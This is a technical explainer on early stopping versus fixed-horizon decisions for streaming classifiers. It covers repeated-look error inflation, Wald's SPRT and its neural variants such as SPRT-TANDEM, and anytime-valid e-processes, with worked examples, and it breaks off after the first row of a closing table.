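# Stopping early or waiting for a fixed horizon: anytime-valid decisions in machine-learning classifiers

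## Deciding now or waiting for the whole input

Many machine-learning classifiers receive their input in pieces. A moderation system reads a discussion thread post by post, a video classifier gets one frame at a time, and a monitor follows an AI agent (a program that works through a task in many steps) as it takes each step. Such a classifier can decide once, after an amount of input fixed in advance, or it can check after every piece and stop as soon as it has enough evidence. Stopping early saves time and computation, and sometimes it prevents harm, since a false rumour keeps spreading while the classifier waits for the rest of the thread. However, a classifier that waits has more evidence and usually makes fewer errors.

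The choice between deciding now and waiting for more data is older than machine learning. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig saw in 1929 that analysing data in stages can be more efficient than analysing them once. Abraham Wald developed the idea during the Second World War, and the US National Defense Research Committee thought his results useful enough to keep them from the enemy. Researchers later used related methods in clinical trials. Much of the vocabulary for classifiers that can decide early comes from this work.

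### The terms

A classifier that checks a phone call for a scam receives the call as a *stream*, one input that arrives piece by piece. After a minute, it has a *prefix*, the part of the stream that has arrived so far. The *horizon* is either the point by which the classifier must decide or the stream's full length. Here it is the moment when the customer is about to confirm a transfer, because a warning after that is useless.

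A *stopping rule* determines when to stop from the prefix alone. The *stopping time* is the moment when the rule's condition is met, which is random because it depends on the input. Hanging up as soon as a caller asks for a password is a stopping rule, but hanging up one minute before the request is not, because that requires knowing the future. A *fixed-horizon decision* is made at a time set in advance, such as three minutes into the call.

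The *null class* is the harmless one, here honest calls. The *false alarm rate* is the probability that a rule ever flags a stream from the null class. For the phone customer, this is the share of honest callers she hangs up on at any point in the call. *Power* is the probability of flagging a stream from the class one wants to catch, here the share of scam calls she cuts off. *Detection delay* is how much of the stream has passed when the rule flags it. A customer who hangs up on scammers in the seventh minute may have the same power as one who does so in the second minute, but with a much longer delay.

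### A running example

Suppose a detector checks each item in a stream, such as each post in a thread, and flags some as suspicious. It flags each item with probability 0.6 in a bad stream and 0.3 in a harmless one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the items are independent, though real posts rarely are. One flagged item is weak evidence, so the decision about the stream depends on the number of flags. How many items must the detector check to hold both the false alarm rate and the chance of missing a bad stream to 5%?

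After n items a harmless stream has 0.3n flagged items on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.21n). A bad stream has 0.6n, with a standard deviation of √(0.24n). A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. The cutoff therefore has to lie that far above the harmless average and equally far, in the other curve's units, below the bad one. The gap between the averages, 0.3n, must have room for both margins, and solving for n gives

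$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.3\times 0.7}+1.645\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{0.6-0.3}\right)^2 \approx 27.0$$

The exact binomial probabilities give a fixed horizon of 28 items, one more than the approximation. With 27 items, no cutoff keeps both error rates below 5%. Flagging the stream when at least 12 items are flagged gives a false alarm rate of 8.0% and misses 3.4% of bad streams, while a cutoff of 13 gives 3.6% and 7.4%. With 28 items and a cutoff of 13, the false alarm rate is 4.9% and the miss rate is just under 5%.

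Even here, a reader can stop before the end of the 28 items without changing any decision. Once 13 flagged items have arrived, nothing that follows can change the verdict, and once 16 unflagged items have arrived, the stream can no longer reach 13 flagged ones. Stopping at whichever comes first takes on average about 21 items for a bad stream and 23 for a harmless one. Statisticians call this curtailment. Stopping any earlier means deciding while later items could still reverse the verdict, which changes the error rates.

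### What repeated checking does to the error rate

Suppose a moderator runs a fresh 5% test after every item. He flags the stream as soon as its count of flagged items is so high that a harmless stream of the same length would reach it at most 5% of the time. Three flagged items out of three are enough, since that happens to a harmless stream 2.7% of the time. Four out of five or six out of ten are also enough. Each test alone has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, but running them one after another flags 5.5% of harmless streams by item 7, 7.7% by item 10 and 13.1% by item 28.

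Only 4.9% of harmless streams have 13 or more flagged items when the 28th item arrives, but another 8.2% cross the moderator's line earlier and fall back below it by the end. Stopping at the first crossing turns these 8.2% into extra false alarms, which waiting for all 28 items avoids.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in a 1969 paper on repeated significance tests. The table shows it for normally distributed data and a conventional two-sided 5% test at evenly spaced looks, where a look is an analysis of all the data so far. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints the 1969 values for 10, 20 and 100 looks. *Sequential Analysis* credits the 1969 paper with the values for 5 and 1,000 looks. The rounded value for two looks is from *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev,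 Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017). The last column shows the rate that the same number of unrelated tests would produce.

| Looks at a nominal 5% | Actual false alarm rate | If the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | almost 100% |

The inflation is far below the values in the last column because successive looks share most of their data. According to the lecture notes *Early Stopping*, the correlation between the test statistic at look j and at a later look k is √(j/k) when the looks are evenly spaced. Looks 19 and 20 have a correlation of 0.97, so look 20 adds little chance of a new error.

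Recent simulations agree with the old calculations. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter for students of clinical trials, reports false positives in 19% of 10,000 simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, each with ten looks at groups of 30 patients. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 37.6% for 100 looks. According to the same review, these values are specific to one monitoring scheme, because the inflation depends on the number and spacing of the looks.

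The increase in the false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of data. For yes/no outcomes tested after every item, which are closer to the running example, Ludbrook's table gives 10.7% by item 20 and 22.7% by item 100. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post that re-simulated the 1969 table for a fair coin, gives 10.0% and 22.7%, with 13.7% by item 30. The rate rises more slowly for counts because the first few items cannot produce a significant result. Even five heads in a row has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, whereas normal data can produce a false alarm at the first look. The 25% figure for 20 looks is therefore more than twice the actual rate for a stream of yes/no items, though that rate is still about twice the nominal one.

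Each additional look raises the false alarm rate, though slowly. Measured in standard errors, a running total of pure noise eventually moves past any fixed cutoff, including the 1.96 used for a 5% test. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), on A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a website), notes that stopping at the first significant p-value can lead to a false alarm rate of 100% if the sample can grow without limit. The rate stays far below 100% for a thread of 28 posts, but it can approach 100% for a server log with no natural end.

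Wetterslev and colleagues describe a medical case involving four trials in which doctors cooled comatose survivors of cardiac arrest to 33–34°C. The pooled result reached P = 0.05. For ten years, international guidelines recommended cooling, and nobody ran another randomised trial comparing it with no temperature control. When a further trial comparing 33°C with 36°C was added, the pooled result was no longer significant. Wetterslev and colleagues call the earlier finding a false positive. This is plausible but not certain, because the new trial controlled temperature in both arms and so did not test whether preventing fever helps. Still, the field had in effect used the 5% threshold as a stopping rule without adjusting it.

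The standard remedy is a stricter threshold at each look. For ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each one holds the overall false-positive rate at 5%. McPherson explained this to physicians in a two-page note in 1974, which Gluud and Thorlund (2025) revisit in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

### Two clocks

Early stopping can apply to a decision about a single stream or a decision about the classifier itself. The stream clock advances with each item in a stream, and the decision might be whether a thread is harmless. The test clock advances with each labelled example used to judge the classifier, and the decision might be whether it works well enough to deploy or has gone wrong since deployment. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) discuss the test clock in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, where they observe that a deployed classifier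 accumulates data continuously and that people may stop, audit or update it at any time. Their example of a null hypothesis is that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A false alarm then means judging a calibrated classifier to be miscalibrated.

The mathematics of peeking is the same whether a classifier is reading one stream or an evaluator is testing the classifier, but the consequences differ. When a classifier reads streams, a 5% false alarm rate applies to every harmless one, so a platform with a million harmless threads wrongly flags about 50,000 of them. When an evaluator tests a classifier, 5% is the risk of one wrong verdict about that classifier. Labelled examples that an evaluator draws at random are close to independent, while posts in a thread reply to one another and neighbouring video frames are nearly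 identical. The figures from clinical trials and A/B tests are comparable to those for testing a classifier, since each patient or visitor is one example and the question is about the treatment or the website. They carry over to a single stream only as far as its items behave like separate observations.

Both clocks can run at once. Suppose an evaluator labels 20 finished threads a day to check whether the 28-item rule keeps its false alarm rate at 5%. The rule decides only once per thread, at item 28, so it commits no peeking error within a thread. But if the evaluator runs a 5% test each evening on all the labels so far and stops the first time the result is significant, she commits a peeking error on the test clock.

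### Five ways to choose the moment

Researchers have developed five main approaches, most of which can serve on either clock.

- Likelihood-ratio tests, of which Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is the model, stop once the prefix is sufficiently more probable under one class than under the other.
- Anytime-valid methods track a running measure of evidence, the e-process, that bounds the false alarm rate whenever one stops; in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a simulation with checks after every ten survey respondents, from 100 to 2,500, kept false positives below 5%.
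- Calibration takes the scores of an already trained classifier and sets the stopping threshold on labelled examples held out from training.
- Cost minimisation puts a price on each kind of error and on delay, and stops when further waiting would cost more than it is likely to save.
- The fixed horizon means deciding once, after a set amount of evidence, or at a few planned looks with stricter thresholds, as in the group sequential tests common in clinical trials.

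## Stopping when the likelihood ratio is large enough

The moderator who ran a new test after every item flagged too many harmless threads because each test had its own 5% allowance for error. The SPRT, which Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), has one allowance for the whole stream. It tracks the likelihood ratio and stops when the ratio leaves an interval that the user chose before the first item arrived.

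The likelihood ratio is the probability of the prefix if the stream is bad, divided by its probability if the stream is harmless. The ratio starts at 1. In the running example, a flagged item has probability 0.6 in a bad stream and 0.3 in a harmless one, so it multiplies the ratio by 2. An unflagged item has probabilities 0.4 and 0.7, so it multiplies the ratio by 4/7. If the ratio reaches an upper threshold B, the test flags the stream. If it falls to a lower threshold A, the test clears the stream. Otherwise, the test waits for the next item.

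Suppose the thresholds are 19 and 1/19, and the first seven items are all flagged except the third. The ratio goes 2, 4, 2.3, 4.6, 9.1, 18.3 and 36.6, so the test flags the stream at item 7. Three flagged items out of three were enough for the moderator, but they bring the ratio only to 8.

### Deriving the thresholds

Call the false alarm rate α and the chance of clearing a bad stream β. Take any prefix at which the test stops and flags. Its likelihood ratio is at least B, so a bad stream produces this prefix at least B times as often as a harmless one does. Now add up over all such prefixes, whatever their length. Bad streams end in a flag with total probability 1 − β, harmless ones with total probability α, and so 1 − β is at least Bα. The same sum over the prefixes at which the test clears the stream gives the second bound:

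$$\alpha \le \frac{1-\beta}{B}, \qquad \beta \le A(1-\alpha)$$

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, contains this proof in a few lines. The sum covers every moment at which the test could stop, so repeated looks need no further correction. The proof does not use independence between the items.

If the ratio always landed exactly on a threshold, both bounds would be equalities. Solving them for the thresholds gives

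$$B = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad A = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates at 5%, B is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A is 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

The ratio usually jumps past the threshold, as it did above when it went from 18.3 to 36.6. This overshoot generally makes the real error rates lower than the planned ones. For thresholds of 19 and 1/19, the two bounds together imply that α and β add up to at most 10% and that neither exceeds 5.3%. In the running example, calculating over all possible sequences gives a false alarm rate of 3.7% and a miss rate of 4.0%. A user who needs a strict 5% cap on false alarms can set B to 20, since α is never more than 1/B. That bound is a case of Ville's inequality, on which the anytime-valid methods rest.

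### How many items the test needs

The expected length of the test follows from Wald's identity. On a log scale, each item adds to or subtracts from a running total, and the expected final total equals the expected number of items times the average change per item. In a bad stream, 60% of items add 0.693 (the log of 2) and 40% subtract 0.560, for an average gain of 0.192 per item. The test ends at +2.94 (the log of 19) in 95% of bad streams and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so the expected final total is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.192 gives an expected length of 13.8 items. The same calculation gives 14.4 items for a harmless stream, where the total falls by an average of 0.184 per item.

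These figures ignore overshoot. With overshoot included, the test takes 15.7 items on average for a bad stream and 16.0 for a harmless one. The fixed horizon needed 28 items and had slightly worse error rates. Curtailment only reduced the 28 items to 21 for a bad stream and 23 for a harmless one.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test of the same two hypotheses, if neither of its error rates is higher than the SPRT's, needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", because one might expect that a test could be quicker on bad streams by being slower on harmless ones.

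The theorem requires the observations to be independent draws from one distribution and both hypotheses to be simple, meaning that each specifies that distribution completely. In the example, every harmless stream must have a flag rate of exactly 0.3 and every bad one exactly 0.6. If a stream's rate is about 0.45, the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test takes at least 22 items on average.

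The theorem also concerns averages and sets no limit on any single stream. In the running example, about one stream in ten is still undecided after 28 items, when the fixed-horizon test would have finished. For a moderator with many threads, the average determines the workload. But if a customer is on the phone with a possible scammer and the test is still undecided when she confirms the transfer, the test has failed, however quick it is on other calls.

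### From a classifier's odds to a likelihood ratio

A learned classifier usually breaks the theorem's conditions. The likelihoods are unknown, because nobody can write down the probability of a particular video given that it shows a fake face. The items also depend on one another. Suppose one video frame favours the bad class by a factor of 1.2, which is very weak evidence, and the next 16 frames are copies of it. If the classifier multiplies the factors as though the frames were independent, the ratio reaches 22 and the test stops, even though the copies added no evidence.

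Bayes' rule solves the first problem. A classifier that reads a prefix and outputs a probability p that the stream is bad has in effect output the odds p/(1 − p). These posterior odds equal the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing the stream, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the prefix. It follows that

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{\text{prior odds}}$$

Suppose 20% of the training streams were bad, so the prior odds are 0.25. If the classifier outputs 0.6 for a prefix, the posterior odds are 1.5 and the likelihood ratio is 6. To reach a ratio of 19, the output must rise to 0.83. A classifier trained on equal numbers of bad and harmless streams would have to output 0.95 for the same evidence. The prior odds must come from the training data because the classifier's output reflects them. The share of bad streams in deployment is not used to compute the ratio, but it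 does affect how many of the flagged streams are really bad.

A classifier that scores each item separately needs this correction for every item. With the same 20% share, a flagged item in the running example has posterior odds of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so multiplying the raw odds would count every flagged item as evidence that the stream is harmless. Dividing each item's odds by 0.25 restores the likelihood ratio of 2.

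Researchers still use this conversion to run sequential rules on top of ordinary classifiers. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) gives early warnings of failure in dialogues and in the runs of AI agents built on language models. It converts a classifier's probability at each turn to log-odds and then to a log-likelihood ratio, and applies a stopping rule to the ratio. Alavi and Williamson (2026) use a related division in *CoupleFlow*, which identifies from brain recordings which of several talkers a person is listening to. Their model estimates how probable each talker's speech is given the recording. Dividing this by how probable the speech is without the recording raised accuracy by 5 to 25 percentage points on every dataset. Without this division, the model could choose a talker just because their speech was typical.

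### Allowing for correlated frames

Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, took up the second problem. Their system, SPRT-TANDEM, assumes that each frame depends only on the N frames before it, given the class. N is called the order, and order 0 means independent frames. For order 1 the log-likelihood ratio after t frames is

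$$\log \Lambda_t = \sum_{s=2}^{t}\log o(x_{s-1},x_s)\;-\;\sum_{s=3}^{t}\log o(x_{s-1})\;-\;\log o_0$$

Here o(x) is the odds the classifier gives after seeing only the frames in brackets, and o₀ is the prior odds. For each new frame, the formula brings in the odds for that frame paired with the one before it, then removes the odds for the earlier frame alone, because the total already includes that frame's evidence. If frame 3 is a copy of frame 2, the pair has the same odds as frame 2 alone, so the two terms cancel and the copy adds nothing. For higher orders, the pair becomes a window of N + 1 frames and the single frame becomes a window of N.

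In their survey of ratio estimation for sequences, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out that a classifier trained on a history together with the next item estimates the ratio for both jointly. Getting the evidence in the next item alone requires dividing by the ratio for the history, a step that is easy to forget.

### SPRT-TANDEM and what it achieved

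SPRT-TANDEM uses two networks. The first turns each frame into a list of features. The second, a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from frame to frame), reads the features and outputs class probabilities for windows of up to N + 1 frames. SPRT-TANDEM puts these probabilities into the formula and compares the resulting ratio with Wald's thresholds.

Ebihara and colleagues trained the second network with the sum of two losses. One is ordinary cross-entropy on the class probabilities for every window length. The other, which they call the LLLR, uses the sigmoid function to map the estimated log ratio to a number between 0 and 1, and penalises that number's distance from the true label, 0 or 1, at every frame. Training with the LLLR alone led to higher accuracy than training with cross-entropy alone, but cross-entropy alone led to quicker decisions. Using both gave the best results.

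They tested the system on three video datasets:

- Nosaic MNIST, which they made for the purpose, shows a handwritten digit under noise that clears over 20 frames. The task is to decide whether the digit is odd or even.
- From UCF101, a collection of human actions, they took two classes that look alike in a single frame, handstand push-ups and handstand walking, in clips of 50 frames.
- Spoofing in the Wild (SiW) has 50-frame clips of either a live face or a fake one, such as a photo or a screen held up to the camera.

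The table gives the order-10 version's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two classes. The last column gives the better result from two recurrent networks, LSTM-s and LSTM-m, that decide at a fixed frame.

| Dataset | Mean frames used | SPRT-TANDEM | Best LSTM baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nosaic MNIST | 2 | 93.77% | 89.01% |
| | 5 | 99.37% | 97.91% |
| | 10 | 99.51% | 99.28% |
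| | 19 | 99.51% | 99.52% |
| UCF101 (two classes) | 5 | 95.10% | 93.31% |
| | 15 | 96.85% | 94.59% |
| | 49 | 97.25% | 96.68% |
| SiW | 2 | 99.87% | 99.77% |
| | 15 | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| | 49 | 99.88% | 99.88% |

SPRT-TANDEM's advantage is largest early on. After five frames of Nosaic MNIST, it makes less than a third as many errors as the best baseline, but by frame 19 the two are level. This is consistent with most of the gain coming from stopping at different times for easy and hard videos, since that advantage disappears once every video has run its full length. SPRT-TANDEM had little room to improve on SiW, because a single image is usually enough to tell a live face from a fake.

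The UCF101 figures deserve some caution because the test set has only 105 clips, so each clip accounts for about one percentage point. Ebihara and colleagues trained each model many times and found the differences statistically significant, but their test accounts only for random variation between training runs, not for which clips happened to be in the test set.

The baselines were also trained differently from SPRT-TANDEM, so the table mixes the effect of the stopping rule with that of the training losses. A cleaner comparison uses the same trained network with Wald's thresholds and with a decision at a fixed frame. On Nosaic MNIST, the fixed-frame version needed more frames for the same accuracy. Theory predicts this for independent, normally distributed data, where the SPRT's average length falls towards a quarter of the fixed horizon as the permitted error rates approach zero. At error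 rates of 5%, the average length is closer to half the fixed horizon.

All these results come from sweeping the thresholds and plotting accuracy against the mean number of frames. A user can trade speed for accuracy this way without retraining. The sweeps do not show that a threshold of 19 produces 5% errors, which is what originally made Wald's formula attractive.

### More classes and better ratios

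Miyagawa and Ebihara (2021), in *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp*, extended the method to any number of classes. Their MSPRT-TANDEM estimates a likelihood ratio for every pair of classes and stops when one class's ratio against every other class reaches the threshold. The stopping time therefore depends on the closest competing class. For example, the test can't classify a video as a tennis serve until there is enough evidence against a badminton serve, however little the video looks like swimming.

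They also replaced the LLLR, for which there was no proof that the estimated ratio converges to the true one. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a certain prefix belongs to a bad stream 70% of the time, so its true likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the squeezed ratio is s, the expected LLLR penalty is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s, which keeps falling as s rises to 1, so the LLLR alone pushes the estimated ratio towards infinity. Ebihara and colleagues had argued that the gradient fades before the ratio becomes extreme, and the cross-entropy term pulls the estimate towards the right value, but neither proves convergence.

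The replacement, the log-sum-exp loss, adds up a penalty for each rival class inside a logarithm:

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-\hat\lambda_{kl}}\Big)$$

Here k is the true class and $\hat\lambda_{kl}$ the estimated log ratio of k against a rival l. With two equally common classes, the loss for the prefix above is smallest when the estimated ratio is exactly 0.7/0.3. Miyagawa and Ebihara proved that, under some technical conditions, minimising this loss recovers the true ratios as the training set grows. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true ratios and that training finds the best solution.

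They tested the system on two harder versions of Nosaic MNIST and on two human-action video datasets, UCF101 and HMDB51. One of the MNIST versions hides a digit under noise so dense that people cannot classify a single video, and the evidence has to build up over 100 frames. The system had lower error rates than the baselines at the same mean number of frames, especially early in the stream. The fixed-frame test was again slower with the same ratios.

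Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues showed in *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) that even in well-trained networks, the estimated log ratio tends to level off while the true one keeps growing. They traced this to components that keep a network's internal values within a fixed range, such as the tanh function in recurrent networks. To fix it, they used a function without an upper limit and, for transformers, a layer that sums the evidence across frames instead of averaging it.

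To check the estimates against known ratios, they simulated pairs of normal distributions over 50 frames. The new networks had smaller errors when the true ratios were large, and adding 920,000 training examples to the original 80,000 did not stop the older networks' estimates from levelling off. But the average true log ratio in that simulation reaches 200 by the last frame, while an error rate of one in a million needs a threshold of only about 14, so much of the levelling-off happens after any practical test would have stopped. The results on real video matter more, and there the new networks made fewer errors on all three datasets, mostly late in the stream.

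*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) applies Wald's test in a setting closer to the one he had in mind, where someone puts a yes/no question to several language models one after another. Each answer multiplies the ratio by a factor that depends on how often that model gives that answer when the truth is yes and when it is no. The rule for choosing which model to ask next cancels out of the ratio, so the user can send questions to the faster model without distorting the evidence. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the answers are independent given the truth. A model that misreads a question may well misread it again, and a second identical answer is then weaker evidence than the formula implies.

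### Optimality with an estimated ratio and a deadline

One objection is that the theorem no longer applies to a neural version of the test. Wald and Wolfowitz assumed that the likelihood ratio is known, the items are independent and the stream has no length limit. In the neural version, the ratio is estimated, the frames are correlated and the videos end.

Ebihara and colleagues review a weaker theorem for correlated data in their 2020 paper. If the log ratio grows at a steady enough rate as items arrive, the SPRT's expected length approaches the shortest possible as the permitted error rates shrink to zero. This is somewhat reassuring for a long video in which each scene brings new information, but less relevant to a thread of 28 posts, where the permitted error is 5% and the last ten posts may repeat the first ten.

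They reply that the closer the estimated ratio is to the true one, the closer the test comes to the genuine SPRT. They admit that their estimated ratios tended to flatten out, which may violate the growth condition, but maintain that this did not harm the practical results. The reply is fair as far as it goes, and an example makes it more precise. Suppose a network doubles every log ratio. A test with a threshold of 19 is then really an SPRT with a threshold of √19, about 4.4. It is still the quickest test for the error rates it achieves, but those rates are about 19%, not 5%. Uniform exaggeration of this kind can be corrected with a higher threshold.

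Errors that vary from stream to stream or build up over time do more harm, since no single threshold corrects them. As Chen and colleagues note, the errors at each step add up in the log ratio. A bias of 0.05 per item, hard to notice on a single item, multiplies the ratio by four after 28 items. The same survey finds that none of these neural methods provides error control at an arbitrary stopping time for a fixed trained network. This matters most for false alarms.

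Ebihara and colleagues concede in their reply that, when there is a deadline, the strictly optimal thresholds gradually close in as it approaches. They kept constant thresholds and, when a video ran out, flagged it if the ratio was above 1 and cleared it if the ratio was below 1. They did this because computing the optimal thresholds requires working backwards from the full sequence, which a system deciding early does not have. But one can do the backward calculation in advance on training data, and FIRMBOUND, a later method by Ebihara and colleagues, learns its stopping boundaries this way.

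In the running example, suppose the SPRT with thresholds 19 and 1/19 must decide at item 28 in the same way. The false alarm rate rises from 3.7% to 5.9% and the miss rate from 4.0% to 6.2%, while the average length falls to just under 15 items. Both error rates are about a percentage point higher than with the fixed horizon, but the test reads roughly half as many items. No choice of thresholds would remove that difference in error rates and keep the reduction in length, because no rule can meet the 5% targets with a horizon shorter than 28 items. A somewhat later deadline would make both possible.

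## Error guarantees that hold at any stopping time

Wald's test keeps both its error rates only if the user follows the rule to the end. Real streams often end earlier because an author deletes a thread, a moderator's shift ends or a caller hangs up, and someone has to decide from the items seen so far. In the running example, a forced decision at item 28 raised the SPRT's false alarm rate from 3.7% to 5.9%, even though the deadline was known in advance. *Asymptotic e-processes* (2026) repeats an old criticism of sequential tests, that their guarantee depends on a stopping rule specified completely before the data arrive, and that practitioners routinely violate this condition.

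Anytime-valid inference drops this condition. It centers on a running measure of evidence that a user can act on at any moment, regardless of who stopped the stream or why. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that Wald designed a single stopping time at which to accept or reject, while the newer methods give a guarantee at all stopping times. The guarantee covers only false alarms, because no method is certain to catch a bad stream that ends after two posts.

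### A bet against the harmless class

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* likens this kind of evidence to the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null at odds that would be fair if it were true. Suppose she starts with 1 unit and bets on every item of the running example. In a harmless stream 30% of items are flagged, so fair odds pay 1/0.3 = 3.33 for each unit staked on "flagged" and 1/0.7 = 1.43 for each unit staked on "unflagged". She stakes all her wealth on each item, 60% on "flagged" and 40% on "unflagged", because those are the rates in a bad stream. A flagged item then multiplies her wealth by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and an unflagged one multiplies it by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. These are the multipliers of the SPRT, so her wealth is the likelihood ratio of the prefix.

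In a harmless stream, the expected multiplier is

$$0.3\times 2+0.7\times\tfrac{4}{7}=0.6+0.4=1$$

A *test martingale* is a non-negative process that starts at 1 and whose expected value after the next item, under the null, equals its present value, like a bettor's wealth in a fair game. If the expected next value is at most the present one, as when the odds are slightly against the bettor, the process is a test supermartingale.

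An *e-process* is more general. It is a non-negative quantity, computed from the prefix alone, whose expected value under the null is at most 1 at every stopping time. Its value at any stopping time is an e-value.

Every test martingale is an e-process, because choosing when to quit a fair game does not make it favourable. Once the bettor stops, her wealth is multiplied by 1 in every later round. A stopping rule uses only the items seen so far, so she decides whether to play each round before seeing its item. The expected multiplier is 1 either way, so her expected final wealth cannot exceed the 1 unit she started with.

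### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville published the inequality behind the guarantee in 1939. Take an e-process $E_t$ and a harmless stream. Let τ be the first item at which $E_t$ reaches 1/α, or item n if that has not happened by then. This is a stopping time, so the expected value of $E_\tau$ is at most 1. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, and here it gives

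$$P\left(E_\tau\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)\;\le\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[E_\tau]\;\le\;\alpha$$

The event on the left happens exactly when the process reaches 1/α somewhere in the first n items. The bound holds for every n, so the probability that a harmless stream ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Raising an alarm when the process reaches 1/α therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, however long the stream is and however often it is checked.

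Conversely, every sequential test with a false alarm rate of at most α is equivalent to putting a threshold of 1/α on some e-process, as Ram and Ramdas (2026) note in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*. To see why, take a process that is 0 until the test flags the stream and 1/α afterwards. At any stopping time, the test has flagged a harmless stream with probability at most α, so the process has an expected value of at most α × 1/α = 1 on harmless streams. The moderator's repeated 5% tests flagged 13.1% of harmless streams by item 28, so the same construction with a payout of 1/0.05 = 20 has an expected value of about 2.6 and is not an e-process.

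An all-or-nothing process gives no information until the test ends. Ram and Ramdas build a more useful one from a family of tests with false alarm rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. When the test with rate $1/2^k$ flags the stream, the process rises by $(6/\pi^2)\,2^k/k^2$. The factor $2^k$ cancels that test's false alarm rate, and the remaining factors add up to 1 across the tests, so the expected total never exceeds 1. They prove that if the tests are as quick as possible when the permitted error rate shrinks towards zero, the process grows as fast as possible. If each test instead added 1 when it flagged the stream, the long-run growth rate would be zero.

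### The running example at a threshold of 20

For a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 20. If the first five items are all flagged, the ratio goes through 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the alarm comes at item 5. This happens in 0.24% of harmless streams. In a bad stream, the log of the ratio rises by 0.192 per item on average. The log of 20 is 3.0, so the ratio should reach the threshold after about 16 items on average, or about 17 once overshoot is included.

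A calculation over all possible sequences shows that 3.8% of harmless streams ever reach the threshold of 20, and 3.3% do so by item 28. The rule has less power than the fixed horizon, flagging about 86% of bad streams by item 28 compared with 95%. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) looks for sharper thresholds because 1/α is conservative.

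The difference from the moderator's tests is clearest when somebody else ends the stream. Suppose an author deletes a thread after ten posts, six of them flagged, which was enough for the moderator. The likelihood ratio is 2⁶ × (4/7)⁴ = 6.8, and by Ville's inequality at most 1 in 6.8 harmless streams, or 15%, ever reach that value. The moderator can report the 15% without correcting for the early stop, but it is too weak for a 5% rule. If the author restores the thread, the moderator can continue updating the ratio from 6.8. Ramdas and Wang describe the same advantage for scientists. When a promising but inconclusive experiment leads a second team to run another, the teams can multiply their e-values, even though the second experiment exists only because of the first result.

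Polson and colleagues tested the theory on simulated coins, with a fair coin as the null and a 65% chance of heads as the alternative. They tossed 10,000 fair coins up to 500 times each, stopping whenever the ratio reached 20, which happened for 4.2% of the coins. For biased coins, the formula that ignores overshoot predicts an average of 65.6 tosses before stopping, and the average over 200,000 simulations was 68.2. With a threshold of 100, which corresponds to a 1% false alarm rate, the average was 103.5. Reducing the permitted false alarm rate from 5% to 1% therefore takes about 50% more tosses. At a threshold of 20, the standard deviation was 53 tosses, almost as large as the average, so the average is a poor guide to when any one stream will stop.

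### Why the likelihood ratio grows fastest

The bettor could divide her stake between "flagged" and "unflagged" differently. Every split has an expected multiplier of 1 on a harmless stream, so all are equally safe, but the split affects how quickly she makes money on a bad stream.

Expected wealth is a poor criterion for choosing a bet. If she stakes everything on "flagged", her expected multiplier in a bad stream is 0.6 × 3.33 = 2, compared with 1.43 for the 60/40 split. But she loses all her money at the first unflagged item and cannot win it back. Over a long stream, her wealth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. Ram and Ramdas trace this logarithmic criterion to work on repeated favourable games by John Kelly in 1956 and Leo Breiman in 1961.

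By this criterion no bet beats the likelihood ratio. Write p(x) for the probability of an item under the null, q(x) for its probability in a bad stream, and L(x) = q(x)/p(x). Let M(x) be any other multiplier whose expected value under the null is at most 1. In a bad stream,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{M}{L}\right]=\sum_x q(x)\,M(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_x p(x)\,M(x)\le 1$$

The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the expected log of M/L is at most 0, and M grows no faster than L on average. Statisticians call this property of L *log-optimality*. The table gives the growth for four splits in the running example, along with the number of items, ignoring overshoot.

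| Stake on "flagged" | Multiplier, flagged | Multiplier, unflagged | Mean log growth per item, bad stream | Items to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | 0.71 | 0.172 | 17 |
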